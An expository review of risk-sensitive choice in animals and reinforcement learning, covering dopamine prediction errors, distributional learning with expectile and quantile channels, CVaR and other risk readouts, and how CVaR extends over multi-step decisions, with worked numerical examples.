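# Risk-sensitive choice from learned outcome distributions in animals and safe reinforcement learning

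## Values, prediction errors and two kinds of uncertainty

Risk-sensitive choice depends on the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. A bird makes such a choice when it feeds in a safer field with less food because hawks sometimes patrol the one with more. A delivery robot does the same when it takes a longer corridor because people sometimes step out of doorways in the shorter one. Both have to learn from experience what each choice tends to lead to. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies this kind of learning from rewards and punishments. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have used its equations to describe the activity of dopamine neurons.

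Most of those equations track an average. Distributional reinforcement learning, a newer family of methods, learns the whole probability distribution of outcomes, so a learner can give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. Researchers have used this kind of pessimism to explain anxiety and depression, and to design safer machines. In both cases, it is still unclear whether the pessimism prevents harm or mostly stops the animal or machine from doing much.

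### Return, value and policy

An agent (an animal or a program) finds itself in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. The reward is a number, negative for a punishment. The agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly a partly random one, that picks its action in each state. The *return* is the total reward that follows from a state or an action, usually discounted for delay:

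$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now.

The *value* of a state is the expected return from it, a single number that depends on the policy as well as the state. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, illustrates this with a small grid called cliffworld, where the reward is −1 for each step, +50 for reaching the goal and −100 for walking off the cliff. Under a random policy, the squares along the cliff have low values, even right beside the goal, because the agent often walks off. Under the best policy, their values are nearly 50.

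Jensen then trains two standard algorithms that make a random move on 30 per cent of their steps. Q-learning computes values as if every later move will be the best one, and it learns a path along the cliff edge. SARSA computes values for the moves the agent actually makes, including the random ones, and it learns a path some distance from the edge. Both algorithms learn only averages. An agent that often moves at random, and whose values take this into account, will keep away from cliffs simply to raise its average, so cautious behaviour does not prove a dislike of risk.

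The *critic* is the part of a learning system that estimates returns. The policy, which chooses actions, can be a separate part that the critic trains.

### Learning from prediction errors

A critic could wait until all the rewards are in and then correct its estimate. Temporal difference learning, the method behind most of what follows, makes a correction at every step. It compares what the critic predicted with the reward that came plus the value of the state that came next:

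$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This δ is the *prediction error*. The critic then moves the old value a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the better estimate:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Suppose a light comes on, and a moment later a spout delivers juice worth 4 units. Both values start at zero, α is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| Trial | Error on passing from light to spout | New value of light | Error at juice | New value of spout |
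|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.75 |

On the first trial only the spout gains value. From the second trial on, the light gains value from the spout, although no juice arrives when the light comes on. With more trials both values approach 4 and both errors approach zero. If the spout then delivers no juice, the error is 0 − 4 = −4. The light comes without warning, so its onset moves the animal from a state worth roughly nothing to one worth 4. This produces an error of +4 that training does not remove.

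### The dopamine account

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this arithmetic with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The monkeys received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst after the light and no longer after the juice. When the juice failed to come, firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the juice was due. Firing rose when the outcome was better than predicted, stayed the same when it was as predicted, and fell when it was worse, as δ would.

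A correlation of this kind doesn't show whether the signal causes learning. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments that used light to switch genetically modified dopamine neurons on or off in mice. Mice learned to press a lever that stimulated their own dopamine neurons, and some kept pressing even when each press also brought a foot shock. Reducing the neurons' firing could make mice avoid whatever was paired with the reduction. However, the theory fits mice less well than monkeys. In most mouse experiments, a fully predicted reward still evokes some dopamine response, perhaps because mice judge time less precisely or have had less training.

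The same account places the values in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain to which dopamine neurons send most of their fibres. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, locate them more exactly at the synapses where fibres from the cortex meet striatal neurons. A burst of dopamine strengthens the inputs that were active just before it, at least on striatal neurons that carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor. A light that precedes unexpected juice therefore comes to drive those neurons more strongly, which amounts to a higher value. In the theory's terms, striatal and dopamine neurons together form the critic. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning* extends this assignment from mammals to domestic chicks. The assignment is a simplification, because Subramanian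 and colleagues also list signals of expected reward in many other parts of the brain.

Recent work has made it clearer how the circuit might do the subtraction. In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) gave mice an odour followed by artificial stimulation of dopamine fibres in place of a real reward. Over training, D1 neurons in the striatum responded increasingly to the odour, as expected if they encode value. The dopamine neurons developed a burst at the odour and a dip when the stimulation failed to come. When the researchers drove the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, dopamine neurons responded to the rise and fall of that activity much as the equation for δ requires. The learned bursts and dips were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired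 into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist outside the team, also pointed out that nobody had yet shown that the stimulation changes what the mice choose.

A rival theory, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), holds that the brain works backwards from a meaningful event to its likely causes. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed it, told Mesa that the new results do not entirely exclude it. A virtual reality experiment that abruptly moved mice nearer to a reward or further from it provides evidence against ANCCR. Dopamine jumped or fell with the change in value, a pattern that ANCCR does not generate, according to The Transmitter's commentary *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* The commentary's author led the experiment and so has a side in the dispute. The prediction-error account remains the best-supported explanation of brief bursts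 and dips in dopamine. It is probably too narrow to be a full theory of dopamine, because in some newer theories, as Jensen notes, dopamine also signals errors about movement and salience.

The more important limit for the study of risk is that the classic account gives the striatum only one number per cue. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes that number as the mean.

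### Two options with the same mean

Suppose a learner can press two levers. One always delivers 4 units of reward, and the other delivers 2 or 6 with equal chance, so its mean is also 4. A critic that learns slowly from many presses of each lever learns a value of 4 for the first and very close to 4 for the second. It stores only these values, so it has no basis for preferring either lever. It would be just as indifferent if the second lever gave 8 units half the time and nothing otherwise.

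Animals and people are seldom indifferent between a sure 4 and a gamble that averages 4. A *risk-averse* chooser takes the sure 4, a *risk-seeking* chooser takes the gamble, and a *risk-neutral* chooser has no preference. Changing the sure amount shows how strong the attitude is. A chooser that still prefers a sure 3.5 to the gamble gives up half a unit per choice, on average, to avoid the spread. *Role of serotonin in modulation of decision-making in Parkinson's disease* describes the same test with money, a sure £5 against an even chance of £10 or nothing, and notes that people typically don't think the chance of £10 is worth the risk. The attitude can shift with the stakes. In *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference*, where the gamble was always double or nothing, 12 participants gambled more as the amounts rose and 9 gambled less.

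A mean-only learner can still look risk-averse for two reasons. First, the animal may not value rewards in proportion to their size. If the worth of a reward grows as its square root, the sure lever is worth 2 and the gamble averages about 1.93, so a learner that averages worth instead of units will pick the sure lever. Second, a learner with no attitude to risk may stop trying the gamble after an unlucky outcome. This can happen to a learner with α = 0.5 that always presses the lever with the higher current estimate. The first time the gamble pays 2, the gamble's estimate drops below 4, because halfway between 2 and anything under 6 is less than 4. The learner then moves to the sure lever and never tries the gamble again, so it never corrects the low estimate.

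A learner that has stored "2 half the time, 6 half the time" can instead compare the levers by their worse halves, 2 against 4, and take the sure one, or by their better halves, 6 against 4, and gamble. The *readout* is the rule that reduces a stored distribution to one number for choosing. Changing how the learner learns can also make its choices risk-sensitive. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe an experiment by Niv and colleagues in which people learned about stimuli with equal means and different variances. The model that best fitted their choices used different learning rates for positive and negative errors, and the risk-averse participants were those who learned more from the negative ones.

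### Outcome risk and model uncertainty

The even chance of 2 or 6 is an example of *outcome risk* (aleatoric uncertainty), the randomness that remains when the probabilities are known. After ten thousand presses, the learner knows the odds very well but still cannot predict whether the next press will yield 2 or 6. Outcome risk is also distinct from the mean. If a lever gives a fixed reward with probability *p*, the mean rises steadily with *p*, but *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* shows that the variance is greatest at *p* = 0.5 and zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1.

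*Model uncertainty* (epistemic uncertainty) is ignorance of the probabilities. Suppose a learner has pressed a new lever twice and got 6 both times. The lever may always pay 6, or it may be the gamble. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 4 to 1 that it always pays 6. After five 6s in a row, the odds are 32 to 1, but a single 2 would show that it is the gamble. More presses remove this uncertainty but don't change the outcome risk.

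The two kinds of uncertainty call for different kinds of caution. An agent can reasonably stay cautious about a known gamble forever, but its caution about an unfamiliar lever should fade as it gathers evidence. If caution makes the agent avoid the lever, it gathers no evidence about it and the caution can persist.

Many studies mix the two kinds of uncertainty. For instance, *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (Moeller, Grohn and colleagues, 2021) describes risk preferences as biases towards or away from "uncertainty", a word that covers both. Experimental designs also mix them, since an option that people must learn about by trial and error is at first both risky and unfamiliar.

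Some proposed brain mechanisms also fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model in which a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, ignoring their sign, decides how much control a fear system has over behaviour. The average is meant to fall as the animal learns, so that fear gives way to ordinary reward-seeking. For the lever that pays 2 or 6, it would never fall, because with the value at 4, every press produces an error of 2 in one direction or the other. The animal would therefore stay wary of the lever even after learning its payoffs perfectly.

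In engineering, Mahajan and Seymour do separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Methods that plan for the worst model in a plausible set guard against model uncertainty, and methods that attend to the lower tail of the return distribution guard against bad luck. They also cite work by Shen and Dayan on mice meeting a strange object. The model in that work varied both how strongly a mouse weighted the worst outcomes and how much danger it initially expected, and a high value of either could explain why a mouse hangs back.

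### Safer or only timid

An agent is *safer* than another if it causes a specified harm less often or less severely while still doing the task. It is *timid* if it gives up reward or fails to act without a proportionate reduction in harm. Judging safety or timidity takes more than one number. Suppose four delivery robots each have 100 parcels to carry, one per trip, and a robot loses its parcel whenever it collides with a person.

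| Robot | Trips made | Collisions | Collisions per trip | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| Careful | 100 | 2 | 2% | 98 |
| Reluctant | 20 | 2 | 10% | 18 |
| Careful and reluctant | 50 | 1 | 2% | 49 |

Counting only collisions would rank the careful and reluctant robots equal, and would rank a robot that never leaves its dock best of all. The reluctant robot drives as badly as the ordinary one but makes fewer trips, so its harm per trip is the same, and it is timid. The last robot is harder to classify, and is probably the most common kind in practice. It avoids nine of the ordinary robot's ten collisions, five because it makes half the trips and four because it drives better on the trips it makes. Whether avoiding those collisions justifies leaving 41 parcels undelivered depends on how bad a collision is.

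An agent that avoids harm can be expected to lose some reward. Mahajan and Seymour call the tension between avoiding harm and gathering reward quickly the safety-efficiency trade-off, and they cite theoretical results in which stricter safety limits slow reward learning. Lost reward alone therefore does not prove that an agent is too cautious, because the loss has to be compared with the harm avoided.

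This is only possible if someone has recorded the harm separately. In Jensen's cliffworld, an agent that walks off the cliff on its first step scores −100, and so does one that wanders for a hundred steps without going near the edge. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei start from the premise that some errors, such as a robot injuring the people around it, are unacceptable even while an agent is learning. They therefore propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem, in which the agent maximises its expected return while keeping a separate cumulative measure of harm, on average, under a fixed limit.

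Task completion needs its own column too, because reward does not always measure it. A walking robot that earns a point for every second it stays upright can score well by standing still.

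## How a learned distribution becomes a risk attitude

A small change makes a mean-only critic sensitive to risk. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, kept a single stored value but used different learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. Their main example was an investor who wants good returns but also wants to control risk. They argued against the more obvious method of passing the total return through a utility function that gives large losses more weight, because with many such functions the best action depends on the rewards already collected as well as on the current state. They extended their own method in a 2002 journal paper.

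### Unequal learning rates

The modified update is

$$V \leftarrow V + \begin{cases} \alpha^{+}\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0 \\ \alpha^{-}\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

If α⁻ is larger than α⁺, the learner reacts more to disappointments than to pleasant surprises. Suppose it presses the same lever again and again and the reward *R* comes at once, so that δ = *R* − *V*. The value stops drifting where the average upward push equals the average downward push:

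$$\alpha^{+}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-V)^{+}\big] = \alpha^{-}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V-R)^{+}\big]$$

Here (x)⁺ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Only the ratio of the learning rates affects the resting point, so a single number can replace them:

$$\tau = \frac{\alpha^{+}}{\alpha^{+}+\alpha^{-}}$$

The value that solves the balance equation is the τ-*expectile* of the reward. It equals the mean at τ = 0.5 and falls as τ falls. For an even gamble between 0 and 1, the equation reduces to τ(1 − V) = (1 − τ)V, so V = τ. A learner with α⁺ = 0.03 and α⁻ = 0.07 has τ = 0.3 and comes to value the gamble at 0.3. It would value the lever that pays 2 or 6 at 3.2, so it would choose a sure 3.5 instead.

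Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that the value converges to the expectile with probability one if the rewards are bounded and independent and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. With constant learning rates, the value keeps fluctuating around its resting point. They also show that Faruk Gul's 1991 economic theory of disappointment aversion had already described this kind of chooser. In Gul's theory, people compare each outcome with the value of the gamble itself. That value is the amount at which expected elation is 1 + β times expected disappointment, where β measures the aversion. This is the balance equation with 1 + β equal to α⁻/α⁺.

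Neuneier and Mihatsch control the asymmetry with a parameter κ between −1 and 1, which makes the two rates proportional to 1 − κ and 1 + κ. For a one-step gamble, τ is then (1 − κ)/2. They tested the rule on an artificial share whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it went. An investor held either cash or the share, and paid a fee to buy the share. At κ = 0.3, the learned policy was more reluctant to buy, and at κ = 0.9 it invested in only five of the possible situations. At κ = 1 it never invested, because the price could always fall. This policy lost no money, but Neuneier and Mihatsch call it useless in practice.

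Milder settings of κ did better. In 10,000 simulated histories for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, all starting where a crash was likely, the distributions of total return differed significantly only among the negative returns, so moderate pessimism left the good outcomes roughly as they were. The simulations used a single invented market and a starting point chosen for its danger, but they suggest that the strength of the asymmetry matters a good deal. In tasks with several steps, each error also includes the next state's already pessimistic value, so the bias can build up.

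A fixed asymmetry has trouble with the way people treat probabilities. If a gamble pays 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, its learned value is

$$V = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p)}$$

At τ = 0.3, every chance of winning counts for less than its true value, so a 10 per cent chance counts as 4.5 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 79 per cent. People more typically overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce this pattern by applying a curved function to the prediction error. In one of their examples, the function squares the error, keeps its sign and gives negative errors twice the weight. A 10 per cent chance then counts as about 19 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance as about 68 per cent. The Mihatsch and Neuneier rule is the special case in which the function consists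 of two straight lines.

### Many channels in parallel

A learner with one value per option can't tell an even gamble that it values at 0.3 from a sure 0.3. It has also built its attitude into the stored number. Both limits disappear if it learns many values for the same option, each with its own τ. Each of these parallel predictors is a *channel*. Lowet and colleagues call those with relatively high α⁺ optimistic, because they settle above the mean, and those with relatively high α⁻ pessimistic. Five channels would learn the following values for three options that all have a mean of 0.5:

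| Channel | Sure 0.5 | Even chance of 0 or 1 | One chance in four of 2, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| τ = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| τ = 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| τ = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Average of the five | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The middle channel learns the mean. The outer channels' values are further apart when the rewards are more spread out, and the values in the last column are lopsided because of the rare large prize. With enough channels, the values together determine the whole distribution.

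This works only if each channel computes its own prediction error. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, simulate two channels with opposite asymmetries, α⁺ = 0.15 and α⁻ = 0.05 in one and the reverse in the other, for a reward of 0.5 or 1.5. With separate errors and no forgetting, the balance equation gives channel values of 1.25 and 0.75. They also simulate a version in which both channels learn from one shared error, the reward minus the sum of the two values. The sum then settles at the mean of 1, but the gap between the channels grows by about 0.05 per trial, because every error, positive or negative, widens it. Some forgetting is needed to limit the gap, which then reflects the typical size of the errors, a measure of spread. A chooser could seek risk by adding part of the gap to the sum or avoid risk by subtracting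 part of it.

A learner can also store a distribution as probabilities or quantiles instead of expectiles. In the algorithm that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, a network learns the probability of each of 51 fixed levels of return. Quantile regression, which Dabney and colleagues applied to the problem soon afterwards, fixes the probabilities and learns the levels. A quantile channel moves up by a fixed step α⁺ after any positive error and down by a fixed step α⁻ after any negative one, however large the error is. It settles where a fraction τ of the rewards falls below it. On the even gamble, the channels at 0.1 and 0.3 end up at 0, those at 0.7 and 0.9 end up at 1, and the one at 0.5 can rest anywhere in between. Implicit quantile networks, introduced in 2018, take τ as an input, so a single trained network can estimate any quantile.

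Quantile and expectile channels respond differently to extreme outcomes. *Learning Rates for Kernel-Based Expectile Regression* (2017) explains that quantiles depend on the order of the observations, whereas expectiles also depend on their size. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.3, the quantile is 1 and the expectile is 0.79. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of 0, the quantile is still 1, but the expectile drops to about −20. A quantile learner needs channels below τ = 0.1 to detect how bad the rare outcome is.

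### From channels to a choice

A readout has to turn all these values into one number, such as their average. Suppose the five expectile channels have learned the even gamble between 0 and 1, and the learner can instead take a sure 0.4, for which every channel has the value 0.4. The channels for the gamble average 0.5, so the learner gambles. Without the top two channels, the gamble's average falls to 0.3 and the sure option's stays at 0.4, so the learner takes the sure option. Halving the weight of the top two lowers the gamble's average only to 0.425, which is not enough to reverse the choice. One theory of depression is that optimistic channels, like the top two here, are lost.

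Averaging all the expectile channels is risk-neutral only for symmetric distributions. In the table, the channels for the option with a one-in-four chance of yielding 2 average 0.64, although the option's mean is 0.5. A chooser that averages its expectile channels will therefore favour long shots, even if the channels are balanced around τ = 0.5. The middle channel alone gives the mean. Evenly spaced quantile channels don't have this problem, because their average approaches the mean as their number grows.

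*Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. (This α is a share of the distribution and has nothing to do with the learning rates.) If q_u is the level below which a fraction *u* of the outcomes falls, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u(R)\,du$$

For the even gamble at α = 0.75, the worst three quarters of outcomes consist of the half that pay 0 and another quarter that pay 1:

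$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.75} = \frac{0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of outcomes contains only zeros, so CVaR is 0. The sure 0.4 beats the gamble in both cases, but at α = 0.25 so does a sure 0.01, even if the prize were 1,000. That is sensible if the zero stands for a fatal accident, but if it stands for a missed meal, the chooser gives up a large expected gain to avoid a small loss.

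Removing optimistic channels is similar to using CVaR, but not identical. On the even gamble, five quantile channels would settle at 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, assuming the middle one, which can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, stops halfway. Without the top two, they average 0.17, which is CVaR at α = 0.6. The expectile channels averaged 0.3 after the same removal. This risk aversion is milder because an expectile channel responds to every outcome, so even the most pessimistic one rises when the prize grows.

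CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst fraction and none to the rest. A more general readout can use any weighting φ over the quantiles, as long as the weights are non-negative and integrate to 1:

$$\rho(R) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,q_u(R)\,du$$

Such a readout is a *distortion measure*, because it is the mean taken after distorting the probabilities. If φ never increases from the worst outcomes to the best, it is also a *spectral measure* and is risk-averse, or neutral when φ is flat. With φ(u) = 2(1 − u), the even gamble is worth 0.25. Reversing the weights to φ(u) = 2u makes the chooser risk-seeking and the gamble worth 0.75, and a chooser that considers only the best quarter of outcomes values it at 1. Weights that are high at both ends overweight both rare disasters and rare jackpots. An equal mix of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.25 is also a spectral measure. It also gives the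 gamble a value of 0.25, but unlike CVaR alone, it responds to the size of the prize.

Subtracting a penalty for variance from the mean is a cruder method. Mahajan and Seymour object that it treats good and bad surprises as equally undesirable. For example, a free ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning 10 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of variance, the ticket scores −2.6, so the chooser would refuse it despite having nothing to lose.

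The choice of readout also determines how easily a system can learn the resulting value directly. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that expectiles are the only risk measures based on the distribution alone that are both coherent and elicitable. A *coherent* measure meets several consistency conditions, including that combining two gambles never makes them worth less than the sum of their separate values. At τ = 0.3, for example, two independent even gambles that pay 0 or 1 are worth 0.6 if the learner values them one at a time and 0.75 if it values their total. A measure is *elicitable* if its correct value minimises some average penalty, so a learner can approach it by small corrections. For expectiles, the penalty is the squared error, weighted differently for outcomes above and below the estimate. Quantiles are elicitable but not coherent. CVaR is coherent,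 but because it is not elicitable, a learner has to compute it from a stored distribution or learn a quantile alongside it.

A policy can also be trained directly on an expectile. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) presents an algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps, and bounds how long the algorithm takes to get near a point where further small adjustments no longer help. The trained policy has a single degree of caution, and changing it would require more training.

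Coherent measures also have an interpretation that links outcome risk to model uncertainty. Bellini and colleagues show that a risk-averse expectile equals the lowest mean an imaginary opponent could produce by multiplying the odds of any one event by up to 1 + β. At τ = 0.3, this factor is 7/3, so even odds of losing become 7 to 3, and the gamble is worth 0.3 as before. For CVaR, the opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. At α = 0.75, the probability of losing rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the value is again 1/3. A chooser that is averse to risk when the odds are known can therefore behave exactly like one that distrusts the stated odds, until experience gives the second chooser a reason to reduce the factor.

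### Three sources of the same choice

An animal that chooses a sure reward of 0.4 over an even chance of 0 or 1 may have learned too low a value for the gamble. It may also have learned the distribution accurately but given extra weight to the worse outcome when choosing. Or its utility may be concave, meaning that each additional unit of reward adds less utility, as in the earlier square-root example.

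| Source of the aversion | Stored for the gamble | Gamble against sure 0.4 | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased learning, τ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 against 0.4 | New outcomes, learned with new rates |
| Biased readout, top two of five channels removed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.3 against 0.4 | New weights on the same channels |
| Square-root utility | Mean utility of 0.5 | 0.5 against 0.63 | A new utility function, usually with relearning |

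Only a change to the readout can always affect choice immediately. An animal that gives its optimistic channels their full weight again will gamble on the next trial. Changing the learning rates has no effect until new outcomes arrive. If both rates in the biased learner became 0.05, the gamble's value would climb from 0.3 and pass 0.4 after about 14 outcomes on average. But a learner that prefers the sure option may never try the gamble that many times, so the effect of biased learning can persist after the bias is gone.

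If a learner converts rewards to utilities before learning, its stored values stay in the old units when its appetite changes, and it has to relearn them. If it instead stores a distribution of raw amounts and applies utility at the moment of choice, the change affects its choices immediately, and the resulting behavior looks much like the effect of a change in readout.

An experimenter can exploit these differences in timing by first letting animals or people learn about the options, then having them choose without seeing any outcomes. A drug or other manipulation acts only during these choices. New learning rates can't explain a shift in preference, because the choices give no feedback to learn from. If the manipulation works only when it acts during the learning phase, biased learning is the likelier explanation. Moeller and colleagues use a theory of the basal ganglia, the group of structures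 that includes the striatum, to predict a fast effect in which positive prediction errors make people seek risk and negative ones make them avoid it. If an error unrelated to the options has this effect on the very next choice, the stored distributions for those options have had no chance to change.

Choices made during learning can help distinguish a concave utility from biased learning. When a gamble has only two outcomes, a concave utility changes how much each outcome is worth, but the learning rate after a win can still equal the rate after a loss. Biased learning makes the rates unequal. In the experiment by Niv and colleagues, a model with unequal rates did best. Mahajan and Seymour report that it was compared with an ordinary model and one with a curved utility. The result is good evidence against utility as the main cause of risk attitude in that task. It is much weaker evidence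 about the readout, because none of the three models included a pessimistic readout of a stored distribution.

An experimenter can use chosen bets to separate utility from the other two sources. Bellini and colleagues describe a procedure with three coin tosses and one further bet. Suppose Ann has a square-root utility and no other bias, and Ben values money in proportion to its amount but has τ = 0.25. Both value an even chance of £100 or nothing at £25, so the experimenter can't tell them apart from that toss. The experimenter next asks what sure amount they would accept in place of a toss between £100 and £25, and then of one between £25 and nothing. Ann answers £56.25 and £6.25, and Ben answers £43.75 and £6.25. Finally, each considers a bet between their own two answers and says how likely the larger amount must be for the bet to be worth a sure £25. Ann needs 50 per cent and Ben needs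 75 per cent, which is 1 − τ.

The answer would be 50 per cent for any utility function if the person had no other bias, so the procedure measures the asymmetry without measuring utility first. A third person who reads an accurate distribution through CVaR at α = 2/3 would also value the first toss at £25, but would need 67 per cent in the last bet. The bets can't show where a bias like Ben's arises, because a pessimistic readout that computed the same expectile from an accurate distribution would also give 75 per cent.

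Adding a guaranteed £1,000 to every outcome is a simpler test. Ann then values the first toss at about 60p less than its mean, instead of £25 less. Ben still values it at £25 less, because adding a constant to every outcome raises an expectile or CVaR by the same amount. The test depends on people counting the bonus together with the gamble, and they may not. Multiplying all the amounts by ten is less useful, because it changes neither Ann's preferences nor Ben's. For the same reason, a fixed expectile or CVaR alone can't explain why the people described earlier gambled more, or less, as the stakes of a double-or-nothing bet rose.

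Researchers have to examine the values stored in the brain to separate biased learning from a biased readout without manipulating anything. Biased learning leaves the stored values, as a group, too low for the rewards the animal received, whereas with a biased readout the values are centred correctly and the animal still avoids the gamble. A stored spread also need not affect behaviour. Mice recorded by Lowet and colleagues licked equally in anticipation of a fixed and a variable amount of water with the same mean, although activity in their striatum distinguished the two. Licking is not a choice between options, so a full test has to record the stored values and the animal's risky choices together.

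## Conditional value-at-risk over many steps

CVaR, as defined so far, applies to a single gamble. An animal crossing open ground or a robot crossing a building takes many risks in a row, learns something after each one and can change course. CVaR can be extended to such a sequence in more than one reasonable way, and different extensions can lead to opposite choices even with the same α.

### Coherence

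The case for CVaR over simpler measures comes from finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four desirable properties and called any measure that has them all coherent. If ρ(X) is what a gamble X is worth to the chooser, the properties are:

- If X pays at least as much as Y whatever happens, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Adding a sure amount *k* adds exactly that amount to the worth: ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) + k.
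- Multiplying the stakes by a positive number λ multiplies the worth: ρ(λX) = λρ(X).
- Two gambles are worth at least as much together as apart: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Finance usually scores risk instead of worth, which turns the last inequality round and gives the property its usual name, subadditivity.

Variance fails this test. The lever that pays 2 or 6 has a variance of 4. Doubling the stakes makes it pay 4 or 12 and raises the variance to 16, when it should rise only to 8. Doubling the stakes is also the same as adding the gamble to itself, so the combined risk of 16 exceeds the sum of the separate risks, which is 8. Subtracting a variance penalty from the mean breaks the first property too, which is why the free lottery ticket scored −2.6 even though it could never pay less than nothing.

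Value-at-risk, a long-standing measure in banking, is the α-quantile itself, the level where the worst fraction α of outcomes ends. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each successful delivery, but 4 per cent of deliveries end in a crash, with a reward of −100. At α = 0.05, the value-at-risk of one delivery is +1, because crashes are too rare to reach the 5 per cent mark. Over two independent deliveries, the chance of at least one crash is 7.84 per cent, and the value-at-risk of the total is −99, far worse than the sum of the separate values, +2. CVaR reflects the risk of a crash even for a single delivery, which it values at −79.8. It values two deliveries at −102.2, which is better than twice −79.8, as the fourth property requires. Embrechts and Wang, who call CVaR expected shortfall, describe this property as the key difference between coherent measures and value-at-risk.

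Coherence concerns one gamble judged at one moment. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) point out in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* that when risk unfolds over several periods, information arrives along the way, and a measure may have to account for later monitoring.

### Fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, brought this problem from finance into psychology, in a paper that also reanalyses human choices. They distinguish three ways of applying CVaR to a sequence. *Precommitted* CVaR applies it once, to the whole return from the starting state:

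$$P_\alpha(s_0) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0, \pi\big]$$

Here π is the policy. *Fixed* CVaR applies the same formula with the same α again at every state, to whatever return is still to come:

$$F_\alpha(s_t) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t, \pi\big]$$

*Nested* CVaR applies it at every state as well, but to the next reward plus the next state's own CVaR:

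$$N_\alpha(s_t) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r_t + \gamma N_\alpha(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, \pi\big]$$

At α = 1, all three give the mean. As α approaches 0, they come to depend only on the worst possible outcome, but they can differ at values in between.

Their first example has two states and α = 0.1. At state A, going left costs 4 for certain. Going right pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B, going right pays 0 for certain, while going left pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Going right at A is the obvious first move, which leaves two plans for B:

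| Plan for B | Outcomes seen from A | CVaR seen from A | CVaR on reaching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (gamble) | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) | 0.7 | −2 |
| Right (safe) | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 0 | 0 |

From A, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the tenth in which the agent reaches B. All of B's outcomes therefore count, and the gamble's score is its average, (0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 2)/0.1 = 0.7. From B, the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes is just the −2.

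A fixed agent at A plans to gamble at B but takes the safe option when it gets there. A precommitted agent gambles as planned because it raises α from 0.1 at A to 1 at B, since reaching B was already the bad luck it had allowed for. A nested agent values B at 0 from the outset, so it plans the safe option and takes it.

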